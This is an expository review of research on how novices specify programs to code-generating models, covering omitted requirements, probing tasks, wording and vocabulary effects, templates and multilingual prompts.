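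A reader can't tell from a prompt alone why a detail is missing. The person may have misunderstood the task. For example, a student who sees that [2, 2, 5] should give [5] might conclude that the program returns the largest number, and then describe that program accurately. Another person may understand the task but never have considered a detail, such as whether capital letters matter. A third may know what they want but leave a detail out because it seems too obvious to mention, as the secretary might with the order of the names.

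Each of these people needs different help. The student who misread the example needs another one, such as [2, 5, 5] giving [2], and advice to write in more detail would not help them. The person who never thought about capitals has to decide how to handle them. The secretary only has to write down something they already know.

One way to tell the cases apart is to ask the person what the program should return for a particular input. A confident wrong answer suggests a misunderstanding, hesitation suggests the person hasn't decided, and a quick correct answer suggests they knew but left it out of the prompt. The test is imperfect because people can make up their minds when asked and then believe they thought so all along.

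Most of the evidence cannot separate these cases, because researchers usually see only what people wrote. Miller could not tell whether his students had worked out adequate procedures and expressed them badly, or whether their procedures became less adequate as the tasks got harder. He thought anecdotal evidence about untrained programmers supported the second explanation. The graduate students' logs are just as ambiguous. After a failure, students often sent further messages to clarify what they meant, but they may have known the missing detail from the start or noticed it only when they saw the wrong program. Counts of the information missing from prompts, which a later section covers, have the same limitation.

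### What students find when they can ask

Probeable problems, which Pawagi and Kumar introduced, show more directly how students work out what a task requires before they write a prompt. A student gets a deliberately incomplete task and can enter inputs, called probes, to see the correct outputs from a hidden reference program. The student sees outputs only for the inputs they think to try, so they have to notice a gap in the task before they can fill it.

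Pawagi and Kumar used five of these problems in a programming contest and analysed the work of 67 students in 26 teams. The students were all computer science undergraduates and active members of computing clubs, so they had more training than most novices. They had 90 minutes and could use any AI tool. Even so, teams handled an average of only 3.88 of the 19 missing details, or about 20%.

The first problem was to find "the index of the smallest positive integer in the list", where the index is a number's position, counted from zero. The description left out what to return if the smallest positive integer occurs more than once (the largest index) or if the list has no positive integer. In the second case, the program must add one to the list's length and return the negative of the result, so the empty list gives -1, [0] gives -2 and [0, -1] gives -3. A team that tried the empty list would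 see -1, a conventional answer for "not found", and might assume that every list without a positive integer gives -1. 63% of submissions were right for the empty list, but fewer than a third handled every list without a positive integer.

Another problem asked for the integer that appears least often, with a hidden rule to return the smallest one if several tied. 93% of submissions gave the right answer for the list [0, 1], but only 54% did for [1, 0]. Many programs returned the first of the tied numbers, which is also the smallest in [0, 1], so a team that probed that list would have seen its wrong guess confirmed.

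Submissions handled some types of omission better than others. For the two problems that didn't specify the type of result, such as a number or text, 59% and 73% of submissions got the type right. No submission followed the full tie-breaking rule in a problem about the best days to buy and sell a stock. In the problem about rearranging numbers, no submission fully handled any of the missing details.

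The 20% figure probably exaggerates how much people overlook in ordinary tasks. Several of the hidden rules were arbitrary; for example, few real clients would want -4 as the answer for a list of three zeros. Pawagi and Kumar concluded that the problems were too hard for the time available. They had no record of the probes, so they could not tell whether teams failed to ask about a detail or asked and drew the wrong conclusion.

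In *Probing the Unknown*, Denny, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used simpler problems with far more people. They set three probeable problems, one a week, in a compulsory first-year programming course for 1,028 engineering students at the University of Auckland. The students wrote the code themselves, so the study concerns how they worked out requirements, not how they wrote prompts.

| Brief | What it left out | Eventually solved |
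|---|---|---|
| Count the integers between a and b in an array | Either a or b can be the larger, and neither counts as "between" | 878 of 930 attempts (94%) |
| Search an array for the smallest even value | Print its position; if it occurs several times, print the positions from last to first; print an error if there are no even values | 809 of 925 attempts (87%) |
| Find the first vowel in a string | "First" means first in the alphabet, so "pear" gives "a"; return it in lower case; return a hyphen if there is no vowel | 801 of 901 attempts (89%) |

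Each problem came with a sample probe that did not reveal what the program should do. In the second problem's sample, the smallest even value was 2 and it was at position 2, so the output of 2 did not show whether the program should print the value or the position.

Denny and colleagues counted the students' 44,068 probes but didn't check what each one revealed, so the count doesn't show how many of the missing details each student discovered. The high success rates don't show this either, because students could also discover details by submitting code that failed. They then received a small mark penalty and saw the first test their code had failed.

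On each problem in the study, more than half of the students who later failed the course submitted no probes of their own before their first attempt at the code. Among students who later got an A, the figure was 5.1% on the first problem and 2.4% on the third. The stronger students also submitted more probes per code submission, and Denny and colleagues associate thorough exploration before coding with fewer incorrect submissions. They point out that this is only a correlation, since students who are motivated or already good at programming may be more likely to probe.

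Habit seems to explain some of the difference. Fewer than a quarter of students with a C grade submitted more than five probes before coding on the first problem, but about 40% did on the later ones. They had probably learned that asking was worthwhile, since their ability to imagine awkward cases is unlikely to have changed that much within two weeks.

The two studies also differ in what students saw after a failure. The contest teams could learn how many tests their code passed, but not which inputs it failed on. They submitted a second time in only 12 cases, and just two of those submissions handled a missing detail that the first had got wrong. The Auckland students saw a failing input, and around nine in ten attempts ended in success. The Auckland students' easier rules and extra time must account for part of the gap, but the results suggest that many students can handle a special case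 once they see it, and that thinking of the case is harder.

Some of the Auckland students resented having to ask. One wrote, "I hate clients that aren't clear about what they want!" A novice who asks a model for a program is in the same position as that client, and usually has no reference program to consult. If nobody has decided what the program should do with two members called Ann Lee, probing won't reveal the answer.

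### Planning first or prototyping first

One response is to plan less and look at a first version sooner, because some requirements are hard to think of in the abstract. The secretary may not realise they also need a record of the names the program removed until they see the shortened membership list. Subramonyam and colleagues say that people normally work on open-ended tasks by planning a little and doing a little, and that their intentions develop as they go. When a model can produce a working version in minutes, there is a good case for starting with one.

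Subramonyam and colleagues also see drawbacks to this approach. Reading each version and rewriting the prompt takes time. People also tend to become attached to the first solution they see and refine it when a different one might suit them better. This may be worse for those who began with only a vague idea. Faster models do little about either problem. People who skip the planning also have less to judge the result against, so they may accept whatever looks reasonable.

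A prototype also reveals some requirements much better than others. A missing button or an ugly layout is obvious as soon as someone uses the application. A wrong rule for ties may look right for months, just as a program that returned the first of the tied numbers looked right on [0, 1]. An imaginary contestant in Pawagi and Kumar's paper discovers a missing requirement by reading the generated code and noticing what it returns for an empty list. A novice who can't read code would have to think of trying an empty list, which takes the same foresight as planning.

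None of these studies compared novices who planned first with novices who prototyped first, so any advice has to rest on how much harm a wrong guess would do and how soon the person would notice it. Prototyping first makes sense when the open questions are about appearance or which features are worth having, and the person can throw the result away, as with a party quiz or a hobby page. Planning first is better when someone else has set the rules, as with payroll, or when the program's actions are hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending emails. It is also better when the important cases are rare, because a quick trial probably won't include them.

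Many programs have both kinds of requirement, and a person can prototype the visible parts while planning the rest. A quick precaution is to write down the right answers for a few awkward inputs before looking at any program. The secretary could make a short test list with two different members called Ann Lee, a name that appears once with capitals and once without, and a blank line, then write out by hand what the list should become. Doing this requires the secretary to make several of the decisions in the table above before the model's first version can influence them. If that version then gives the secretary a new idea, they can add it to the test list before revising the prompt.

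## Deciding what information the prompt must contain

Someone who has worked out what a program should do still has to decide how much of it to write down. Many of the students who wrote prompts for Codex included too little. Lucchetti and colleagues found that missing information hurt the students' prompts more than poor vocabulary did, and that replacing their words with correct technical terms did little to fix failing prompts.

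### The missing rounding rule

One problem in the benchmark uses a function called `total_bill`, which takes a grocery list and a sales tax rate. Each entry in the list gives an item's name, quantity and price. In the first example students saw, the list had six eggs at 0.99 each, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves of bread at 3.50 each. The tax rate was 7% and the answer was 15.44.

One student's first prompt told the model to multiply the second and third items in each entry, add the results, and multiply the sum by "the sales tax plus 1". This describes the calculation correctly:

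$$(6 \times 0.99 + 1 \times 1.49 + 2 \times 3.50) \times 1.07 = 14.43 \times 1.07 = 15.4401.$$

But the test expected 15.44, so the program failed. The student saw the problem and added a sentence telling the model to shorten any longer result to two decimal places. The next program passed every test.

The student understandably left this out, since people expect a bill to have two decimal places. The model could have guessed the rounding, but a program that keeps the exact amount also fits the first prompt. The other two examples gave students no hint about rounding, because their exact answers were 14.43 and 10.5.

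The corrected prompt was still underspecified. "Shorten" can mean rounding a number or cutting off the extra digits. Both turn 15.4401 into 15.44, but a bill of 10.567 would become 10.57 if rounded and 10.56 if cut off. None of the three examples shows which is meant.

Most students solved this problem on their second attempt, after adding a rule about rounding. One student who never solved it wrote four prompts. The later ones described the list in more detail and added the multiplication by quantity, but none mentioned rounding.

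### Counting the clues

To see how often missing information explained failure, Lucchetti and colleagues counted clues. A clue is one piece of information about a function's intended behaviour. Four annotators who had taught Python read the successful prompts for each problem, along with prompts written by experts, and listed the information they had in common. The list for `total_bill` has eight clues:

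- one input is a list
- how the list is structured
- the other input is the sales tax
- multiply each price by the quantity
- add up the items
- apply the tax
- round the result
- return the total

The annotators made such lists for 33 problems. Some include rules that nobody could infer from the function's general purpose. For example, a translation function must write "UNK" for any word missing from its dictionary, and a function that lists the best students must stop at five names.

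The annotators then went through 303 sequences of prompts, each containing one student's attempts at one problem. They marked the clues in the first prompt and recorded whether each revision added a clue, removed one, changed a clue's level of detail or changed nothing of substance. Final prompts that contained every clue succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 40% for those missing at least one.

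This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the clues. The annotators based their lists partly on successful prompts, so a prompt with every clue was bound to resemble those prompts. Students who included every clue may also have understood the task better in other ways.

A more direct test is to delete a requirement from a good prompt and run it again. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, ran this test on ten models. On HumanEval, the benchmark of short prompts written by experts, deleting one requirement lowered pass@1 by an average of 11.8 percentage points. The two strongest models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, each lost 9.7 points, so they were only slightly better at making up for the missing information.

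### Exceptions in both directions

Lucchetti and colleagues found three explanations for most of the incomplete prompts that succeeded. One was that some students had written the answers to the test inputs into the prompt. The resulting programs passed the tests but would have been useless on any other input, so the 40% figure overstates how often an incomplete prompt produces a usable program.

Other prompts succeeded because the function's name supplied the missing information. The student who never mentioned rounding also deleted the instruction to add up the items, but the prompt still worked, probably because the name `total_bill` implies a total. Akli and colleagues tested the effect of names by making HumanEval's descriptions vaguer. Claude Sonnet 4's pass@1 hardly changed when they kept the function names (95.7% before and 96.3% after), but it fell to 89.0% when they also replaced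 the names with vague ones. Part of this drop may come from memorization, because HumanEval is public and a familiar name could lead a model to reproduce a solution from its training data. People who ask for a whole application don't usually supply function names, so they don't get this help.

In the remaining cases, a student who wrongly described the data as text could still get code that worked on lists, because Python's plus sign joins lists as well as pieces of text.

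Some prompts failed even though they contained every clue. In one problem, a student asked for the names of physicists in order of graduation year. The model's program made a list of only the names, without the years, and sorted it alphabetically. The clue lists were also too coarse to include every important detail. The list for `convert`, the function that turns numbers into letters, has no separate clue for capitals, even though the prompt that left out capitals had a pass@1 of zero.

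### What failed first prompts left out

Pădurean and colleagues used one checklist for all six tasks in their C course and applied it to about 1,280 first prompts that had failed. The table shows the share of these prompts that omitted each item on the checklist or described it inadequately.

| Element | Missing, all tasks combined | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Return type (the kind of value the function gives back) | 82% | 63–94% |
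| Expected output (easier tasks only) | 81% | 64–89% |
| Explanation of what the function does | 68% | 34–93% |
| Names of the inputs | 68% | 36–90% |
| The required inputs | 56% | 29–79% |
| Order of the inputs | 38% | 25–58% |
| Name of the function | 16% | 7–33% |

The failed prompts lacked these elements, but that is not necessarily why they failed. Pădurean and colleagues did not check the successful prompts for missing elements, and those may have omitted the return type just as often. One student asked for a program called `foo` that "outputs" the number of negative numbers in an array, and mentioned the array and its size as inputs. This prompt lacks two items on the checklist, the return type and the names of the inputs. But a model can easily infer that a count is a whole number. The word "outputs" may have caused more trouble, since it can mean displaying the count on the screen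 instead of returning it to the program that runs the tests.

Missing explanations are more serious, but many may not have resulted from a choice about what to include. On the task of sorting one section of a list, 93% of the failed prompts lacked an adequate explanation and 94% contained something irrelevant. On the harder tasks the two faults nearly always occurred together, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.93. Pădurean and colleagues suggest the students had misunderstood the problem, in which case more detail would not have helped.

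According to *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (2025), programmers who asked for whole codebases also left information out of their prompts and rarely mentioned error handling or test cases.

### Why more omissions did not mean more messages

Pădurean and colleagues found almost no relationship between the number of mistakes in a student's first prompt and the number of messages the student needed to get a working program. Across the six tasks, the correlation ranged from -0.02 to 0.19, and even the highest figure accounts for less than 4% of the variation in messages. If missing information makes prompts fail, students who left out more should have needed more messages.

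One likely reason is that the checklist gives every element the same weight. The tests accepted any names for the inputs, but omitting them from a prompt still counted as a mistake. Pădurean and colleagues included the names because the diagrams showed them and because good names make code easier to read. Some students also thought the names mattered. The student who had forgotten to call the function `foo` fixed that with one message, then sent another to rename an input from `length` to `size`.

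The averages for each task support this explanation. On the task of counting negative numbers, students whose first prompt failed made an average of 4.8 mistakes and exchanged 7.0 messages with the model. On binary addition, the averages were 3.3 mistakes and 15.9 messages. The checklist for counting negative numbers, the easier task, had one extra element, the expected output, but without it the average would still be 4.2 mistakes. The number of mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how hard a prompt is to repair.

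Dialogue also lets a student repair several omissions at once. In C, the line `int foo(int array[], int size)` gives the function's name, its return type, and the inputs with their names and order, so a student who adds it corrects five entries on the checklist in one message. Pădurean and colleagues found that these omissions tended to occur together and often seemed to disappear together.

The way they chose the prompts could also hide a relationship. Every prompt in the sample had failed, so the study has no comparison like the one between complete and incomplete prompts, where Lucchetti and colleagues found a large difference. The number of messages also depends on persistence, since a student who left out a lot and soon gave up would have sent few. We can't tell from the data how much each of these reasons contributed. But none of them conflicts with the clue analysis, because leaving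 out one decisive detail is enough to make a prompt fail, and adding it may take only one sentence.

### How omissions compound

When a prompt leaves out several details that matter to the person, the model has to guess all of them correctly. Suppose it guesses each of $n$ missing details correctly with probability $p$, and the guesses are independent. Then

$$\Pr(\text{all correct}) = p^n.$$

If a model guesses each detail correctly with probability $p = 0.9$, the chance that every guess is right is 0.59 for five details and 0.35 for ten. With $p = 0.98$, the chance for ten details is 0.82. A model can therefore guess sensibly nearly every time and still produce an application that is wrong somewhere, because an application involves so many details.

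Real guesses are unlikely to be independent, because a person with unusual wishes will find many of them wrong at once. Without independence, if each of $n$ guesses has probability $p$ of being right, the chance that all of them are right can be anywhere from $\max(0,\, 1 - n(1-p))$ to $p$. At $p = 0.9$, the range is 0.5 to 0.9 for five details and 0 to 0.9 for ten.

The simple formula can be far off, as results for requirements that a prompt does state show. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on prompts with up to 12 constraints. When a prompt had eight constraints, the models met each one 40.7% of the time on average and met all eight 5.7% of the time. If the outcomes had been independent, the models would have met all eight less than 0.1% of the time. Part of the difference must come from pooling strong and weak models, since a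 strong model tends to meet most of the constraints and a weak one few.

The formula also assumes that every detail is equally easy to guess. If a model has a 99% chance of guessing each of nine details and a 10% chance of guessing the tenth, its chance of getting all ten right is about 9%. Stating the tenth detail would raise this to about 91%, assuming the model follows the instruction, while stating any one of the others would hardly change it. A person should therefore look for the one or two details that a model is likely to get wrong before reducing the number of omissions.

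Rerunning the prompt also doesn't give an independent chance of $p$ each time, because models often repeat the same wrong guess. When Richter and Papadakis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 their ambiguous exercises, a single generated program was correct 44.0% of the time. Generating 25 programs for each exercise produced at least one correct program for only 52.1% of the exercises. If each program had had an independent 44% chance of being correct, nearly all the exercises would have had at least one.

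### What models supply without being told

Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence on which omissions are safe, although they mostly studied tasks other than programming. They wrote 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks, and varied which ones the prompt stated. The models handled unstated formatting requirements well and unstated conditional ones badly. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case.

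The reasoning model in the comparison, o3-mini, reliably met 44.7% of unstated requirements, while the smaller open model Llama 3.3 met about 37%. Today's models are much stronger than either and probably guess more conventions correctly. But no model, however capable, can determine that a club lets two members share an email address without checking the club's files or asking.

People aren't good at judging which requirements they can leave out. Yang and colleagues took some of their requirements from prompts that developers were already using, and the models met 65.2% of these even when the prompt didn't state them. Much of the developers' effort had therefore gone into instructions that made little difference.

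Models also meet requirements less consistently when the prompt leaves them out. The rate at which they met a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when it was unstated. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to make its answers easy to skim when the prompt did not request this. Such changes don't matter for a program needed only once, but anyone who will ask for new versions over several months should write down the behaviour they want to keep.

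Examples can supply requirements that the text leaves out. One HumanEval prompt describes a function that inserts a number between every two neighbouring items in a list. Akli and colleagues shortened the description to inserting the number into the list, without specifying where. But the prompt still contained an example in which [1, 2, 3] and the number 4 give [1, 4, 2, 4, 3], and a model could infer the rule from that.

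They saw the benefit of such overlap more clearly on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems with long descriptions, explicit limits and several worked examples. Deleting one requirement there lowered scores by only 0.9 points on average, compared with 11.8 on HumanEval. The students who used Codex did not have this protection, because the software showed the examples to them but not to the model.

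### When more requirements stop helping

Stating every requirement in a prompt can make a model less likely to meet each one. Yang and colleagues found that when a prompt stated a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 met each one 79.7% of the time. Some requirements conflicted, but the models also neglected requirements that had no obvious conflict.

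In *SWE-IF* (2025), most of the leading models of the time met every instruction in fewer than half of the coding tasks that had three or more instructions. The models followed more instructions when they received them over several turns than when they received them all at once.

Yang and colleagues also used software to search for the best set of requirements to include in a prompt. The resulting prompts were 41% to 45% shorter than the originals, and the models met slightly more of the full set of requirements, including those the prompts no longer mentioned. In a website-building test, this method cut a prompt from 431 tokens to 121 and raised the share of requirements met from 44% to 47%. A novice can't run this kind of search, because it needs an automatic check for every requirement. But the results suggest that leaving out what a model does anyway can make the remaining instructions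 more effective.

An accurate detail can mislead a model. Akli and colleagues describe a problem about finding the shortest route that visits every city on a road network. The prompt set an upper limit on the length of a road, and the model used a method that gave 14 instead of the correct answer, 11. When they deleted the limit, the model used the right method. They think the model associated the limit with a different kind of problem. On LiveCodeBench, deleting a requirement turned an average of 29 failures per model into successes, and 39 successes into failures. They generated only one program from each version of a prompt, and some results would probably have changed after any small edit. Still, on 14 problems, deleting a requirement helped at least two models and hurt none.

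This is a poor reason for novices to leave out something they care about. They can't tell which true statement will mislead the model. Few of them write anything close to 19 requirements, and for most, missing information is a much bigger danger.

### Which additions are worth the effort

In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) compared different kinds of added information in an experiment with 72 people. All had taken a course on software requirements, so they had more training than novices. Each worked with GPT-4o on one of two Python tasks, either suggesting meeting times or checking whether limited resources could satisfy a set of requests. Onagh and Nayebi randomly assigned the participants to three groups of 24.

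Onagh and Nayebi compared three groups. One could start prompting immediately. Another first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third had a longer template that also asked for rules that must always hold, things the program must never do, edge cases and rules for breaking ties. The researchers then ran each program on 33 hidden tests. On average, programs failed 21.5 tests without a template, 19.7 with the short template and 11.4 with the long one.

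The short template had a space for constraints but only a small effect, which suggests that a general heading does little to help people think of what they have missed. A specific question, such as "What must the program never do?", may work better. The long template helped most in tests of rules that must always hold, where the failure rate fell from 93% without a template to 31%.

The size of the overall benefit is uncertain. After adjusting for the task, Onagh and Nayebi estimated that the long template cut failures by about half, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 7% to 76%. The template also made people plan, so the improvement may not come only from the information the model received. Onagh and Nayebi couldn't separate the effects of individual headings well, because people who used the long template tended to fill in many of them.

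Even with the long template, only one program passed all 33 tests. The tests included rules that Onagh and Nayebi considered plausible but had not put in the brief, so some failures may reflect reasonable disagreement about what the program should do. When they prompted the model, participants with the long template mentioned only 60% of the elements they had written down, and those with the short one mentioned 45%.

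### What to state and what to leave to convention

No experiment with novices has tested a rule for choosing these details. The evidence supports stating a detail when a sensible stranger could easily choose differently, when a wrong choice would do real harm, or when the person writing the prompt would be slow to notice a wrong choice. By this standard, `total_bill` needed its rounding rule, and a payroll program needs one even more.

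A person who only wants to use the finished program can usually let the model choose the programming language, the method and the names inside the code. Return types and the order of inputs matter when other code has to call the function, as it did in the students' tests. For a whole application, the details that matter are those that affect other people or software, such as the column headings in a file that the club's accountant will import.

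A secretary who wants to remove duplicates from a membership list might write:

> Remove duplicate entries from the membership list. Two entries are duplicates only if the name and the email address both match, ignoring capital letters. Keep the entry with the most recent payment. Save the result as a new file and do not change the original.

The prompt doesn't mention the order of the names. The secretary would object if the program shuffled them, but most programs would keep the order, and the secretary would soon notice if one didn't. The prompt also doesn't say what to do with an empty list, because the club will never have one. One more line, giving an example of two members called Ann Lee with different email addresses, would guard against a misreading of the prompt's second sentence.

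The prompt still doesn't cover missing email addresses. If neither Ann Lee has given one, a program could treat the two blanks as a match and delete one of their records. The secretary might not find out until that member complained, so the prompt should include a sentence about this case.

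## Choosing the wording and the level of detail

Models work well with plain words for basic programming ideas. Many beginners blame their failed prompts on not knowing the right technical terms, but the evidence is mostly against this. Wording does the most harm when it names the wrong thing or can be read in two ways.

### Why students blamed their vocabulary

After the sessions with Codex, Nguyen and colleagues asked their 120 students how they thought "Charlie", the study's name for the model, worked. The most common answer, from 46 students, was that it relied on keywords. Thirty of these students had only a general idea of how, while the other 16 described a lookup in which each keyword retrieves matching code from a dictionary or database. Only 19 students compared Charlie to a language model such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and their success rate was slightly higher than the others' (27%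 against 22%).

Many students wrote as if the keyword theory were true and a prompt without the right term could never retrieve the right code. When asked what they did after a prompt failed, 21 said they added coding language. Over the session, 31 felt their prompts had become more technical, while 11 had moved towards writing as they would to a person. One student who had switched to technical terms admitted that "there wasn't really any evidence behind that".

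Another student did have some evidence for the keyword theory. They had forgotten to mention that the function returns something, and when they added this, the new code contained a return statement. The student took this as a sign that "computerized words" gave them more control. But the revision had also supplied a missing fact, so the student couldn't tell whether the wording or the fact had helped. Revisions that add a technical term often add information too, which makes the theory hard to disprove by trial and error.

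Nguyen and colleagues rejected the lookup theory but agreed with the students about the terms. In their view, models trained on experts' code and documentation are better suited to experts' vocabulary, which would put people without training at a disadvantage. Babe and colleagues had found that some technical terms were more common in successful prompts. That correlation could mean the terms help, or just that students who know the terms also describe tasks better.

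### Swapping the words

To separate these explanations, Lucchetti and colleagues changed only individual words in the students' prompts. They took each student's first and last prompt for each problem, 953 in all, and marked every reference to 12 programming concepts, such as text strings, lists, loops and returning a result. They compiled 65 replacement terms from the words students had used, including standard terms like "integer" and non-standard ones like "whole number".

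Lucchetti and colleagues used software to substitute one term at a time in prompts, for example changing "Convert the input into integers" to "Convert the input into whole numbers". Two open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and the larger 70B, each generated 200 programs from every version of a prompt. The researchers then compared pass@1 before and after each substitution.

Lucchetti and colleagues found no evidence of significant gains from correcting the terms in prompts. If poor vocabulary had caused the failures, standard terms should have fixed some of the failing prompts. The larger model did slightly better with "argument" for a function's input and "change" for converting a value to another type. But 65 replacements on two models make 130 comparisons, so a couple of small gains could easily be due to chance. "Change" is also the plainer word, so that gain wouldn't support using more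 technical terms.

Some replacements did make prompts worse. The table gives examples for six concepts.

| Concept | Lowered success on both models | No reliable effect on either model |
|---|---|---|
| String (a piece of text) | "character", "set of characters" | "string" |
| List | "set", "brackets", "set of brackets" | "array", "array list" |
| Returning a result | "print", "display" | "output", "produce" |
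| Integer | none | "whole number", "int" |
| A function's input | none | "input", "value provided" |
| Looping through items | "run a for loop through", "execute a for loop with" | "look through", "run through" |

How technical a word sounds doesn't explain this pattern. "Whole number" and "value provided" are everyday phrases, and they did no reliable harm. "Set" sounds like a programmer's word, but in Python a set is a different kind of collection, one that has no order and drops repeated items. "Print" tells the program to show the answer on the screen instead of returning it. By the estimates for both models, a prompt that worked half the time with "return" would work only 5% to 6% of the time with "print".

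The results for the phrases about loops are harder to explain. "Run a for loop through" is closer to Python than "look through", but it was the one that made the results worse. Automatic substitution may have produced some awkward sentences, and the students' own phrasing may have suited the task better.

The experiment changed one concept at a time, so it didn't test what would happen if an expert rewrote a whole prompt. Prompts that already used the standard term stayed the same, so including them would make any benefit to the others look smaller. All the prompts it tested came from students who had taken a course, although Lucchetti and colleagues also read prompts by Feldman and Anderson's non-programmers when they compiled the replacements.

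The 12 concepts were also very basic. A more specialised term can help, but only because it carries information that a plain description might leave out. For example, "median" specifies a complete rule for finding the middle value of a list. Someone who doesn't know the word has to describe that rule and may forget to say what happens when the list has an even number of items.

Lucchetti and colleagues called their result surprising, and also disappointing because teaching students vocabulary would have been easier than teaching them how to choose what to include. Three of them had worked on the study by Nguyen and colleagues, which had supported the students' view of technical terms.

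### Clear words with two readings

A few prompts failed because of their wording even though they contained every clue on the annotators' lists. One student had to write a prompt for a function that adds up the masses of the planets in a dictionary. The student told the model to add an entry to the total "if the key is a planet", which most people would understand. But the function's input, the dictionary, was also named `planets`, and the model wrote code that checked whether each key was in `planets`. Every key passes that check, so the program added up every entry.

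Another student's prompt for the same problem mentioned that the names began with a capital letter. The model treated the capital letter as part of the definition of a planet, and the prompt worked once the student deleted that line.

In a different problem, the program had to capitalise every other letter of a text. Three students got code that capitalised the right letters but moved them to the front, so "abcd" would become "ACbd" instead of "AbCd". The students hadn't asked for the letters to move, and they had no reason to think they needed to forbid it.

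Different wording, such as "if the name is one of the eight planets", might have prevented these errors, and so might an example in the prompt showing that "abcd" should become "AbCd". More technical vocabulary would not have helped. Such an ambiguity is hard to see before the program goes wrong, because the writer already knows which reading they mean.

### Describing the result or the steps

A prompt can describe the result a person wants or the steps for producing it. Giacaman and colleagues used this distinction to sort the comments their second-year Java students wrote for GitHub Copilot. A "what" comment states the intended result or behaviour, such as returning false if an amount is negative. A "how" comment gives a procedure, such as going through a list and removing any item with a certain name. A "why" comment gives the reason for an action or a restriction.

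Of the comments, 77% were "what", 21% were "how" and 0.4% were "why". The rest contained no real instruction. Students wrote "how" comments, which describe steps, mainly when the code repeated an action or did several things in a row. They described steps in 57% of comments about loops and 94% of those about blocks with several actions, compared with 18% for ordinary conditions and almost none for returning a value.

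The 94% is partly a result of the definitions, since a comment that covers several actions is likely to read as a sequence of steps. The students could also copy the procedure from the finished code, which was visible in a screenshot. Someone who has only an idea of what they want might describe steps less often, or describe worse ones. A language model sorted the comments, and its labels matched a researcher's on 92.5% of a sample of 200.

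Nearly every submission eventually passed, so the study can't show which kind of comment works better. Both have risks. Suppose the club secretary writes, "Go down the list and delete any entry that matches an earlier one." This is easy to follow, but it keeps the first entry, and the secretary wanted the one with the most recent payment. Asking for that entry instead leaves the procedure to the model, which will probably choose a suitable one.

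Steps are more useful when the method is part of what the person wants, such as a club's own formula for late fees, or when a model has chosen a bad method. Reasons may also be worth including, though students hardly ever gave them. If the secretary explains that the list is for posting one letter to each household, a model has some basis for deciding how to handle two members at the same address. None of these studies measured whether giving reasons helps.

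### Showing people a wording that works

*What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) calls choosing a suitable level of detail "abstraction matching". People know what they want but have to find a description that the system will reliably turn into the right action. They usually learn to do this by trial and error or from general examples that may have little to do with their task.

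Liu and colleagues proposed grounded abstraction matching as an alternative. The model turns the person's request into code, and software then translates the code into short steps in plain English that would make the system do the same thing again. The person can edit these steps and submit them as the next request. Because the steps come from the code, they show how the system interpreted the request and what level of detail it can handle.

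In their example, a journalist has a spreadsheet that lists each astronaut's total hours in space and missions. Joseph Acaba has 3,307 hours and two missions, "STS-119 (Discovery), ISS-31/32 (Soyuz)", so his average is 1,653.5 hours. The journalist asks the system to "calculate average mission length", and some cells come back empty. The restated steps show that the program divided the hours by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions. This counts only one of Acaba's missions, and none for astronauts who never flew on an STS mission. The journalist changes the step to count the commas and add one, which gives the right number of missions.

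The first request described only the result, and the model produced a bad method for reaching it. To fix this, the journalist needed to see the method in words they could understand, but didn't need to know any Python.

Liu and colleagues built this into Microsoft Excel, using Codex to write code that users never saw. They had to choose between words that suited the model and words that suited people. "String" worked very well with Codex but meant nothing to most spreadsheet users, so they tried "text", which the model handled consistently. When they fed the restated steps back into the system, the new code gave the same output as the original code about 85% of the time.

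They then compared the tool with a strong alternative in an experiment with 24 people. Half used the restated steps, and the other half used a version that gave general advice to break the task into steps, specify the type of result and avoid relying on background knowledge. Only three of the 24 had little or no programming experience, and 14 were moderately or highly experienced, so this was not a study of novices.

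Everyone completed all three spreadsheet tasks. People with the restated steps averaged about 33 minutes and the others about 28, but the difference was not statistically significant. The groups also didn't differ reliably in the number of requests they made or in their ratings of usability and mental effort.

Seeing the restated steps helped people deal with failures. One task asked how many Super Bowls the city of New Orleans had won, and the system sometimes counted games played in New Orleans. A participant with little programming experience saw at once from the steps that the program had used the "Host City" column, and told it to use "Winner". People who saw the steps were also more likely to notice that an answer was partly right and build on it. They moved on to a next step 19 times, compared with 7 in the other group. In interviews, they said they trusted the results more and had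 a better sense of which words worked.

The sample was small, and some of the findings rest on people's own reports of their confidence, which may not match their accuracy. The findings suggest that restated steps help people understand a failure, but the experiment gives no evidence that people finish sooner or with fewer attempts. The steps also can't reveal a requirement that the person never thought of. If the journalist had not considered whether time on the ground between missions counts, reading the restated calculation would not have brought it to mind.

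### Prompting in other languages

Most research on novices' prompts uses English, but many people would rather describe a program in another language. The professor who built an application with Google's tool worked in Romanian. Two studies from 2026 measured the effect of language by giving models the same tasks in several languages.

Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, translated 460 tasks from English into Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian, and native speakers corrected the translations. On the Python tasks, all three models did better in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o mini, for example, passed 30.0% of the time in Chinese and 23.4% in English. On the Java tasks, Claude 3.5 passed 37.1% of the time in English but 17.9% in Hindi, while GPT-4o mini did about equally well in both languages.

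The language of the prompt sometimes changed how a model interpreted a task. In one task that involved collecting related items, the program from the Chinese prompt removed duplicates and passed the tests, while the program from the English prompt kept them and failed. Afrin and colleagues saw similar differences in other tasks, so the language of a prompt can affect what a model guesses about an unstated detail.

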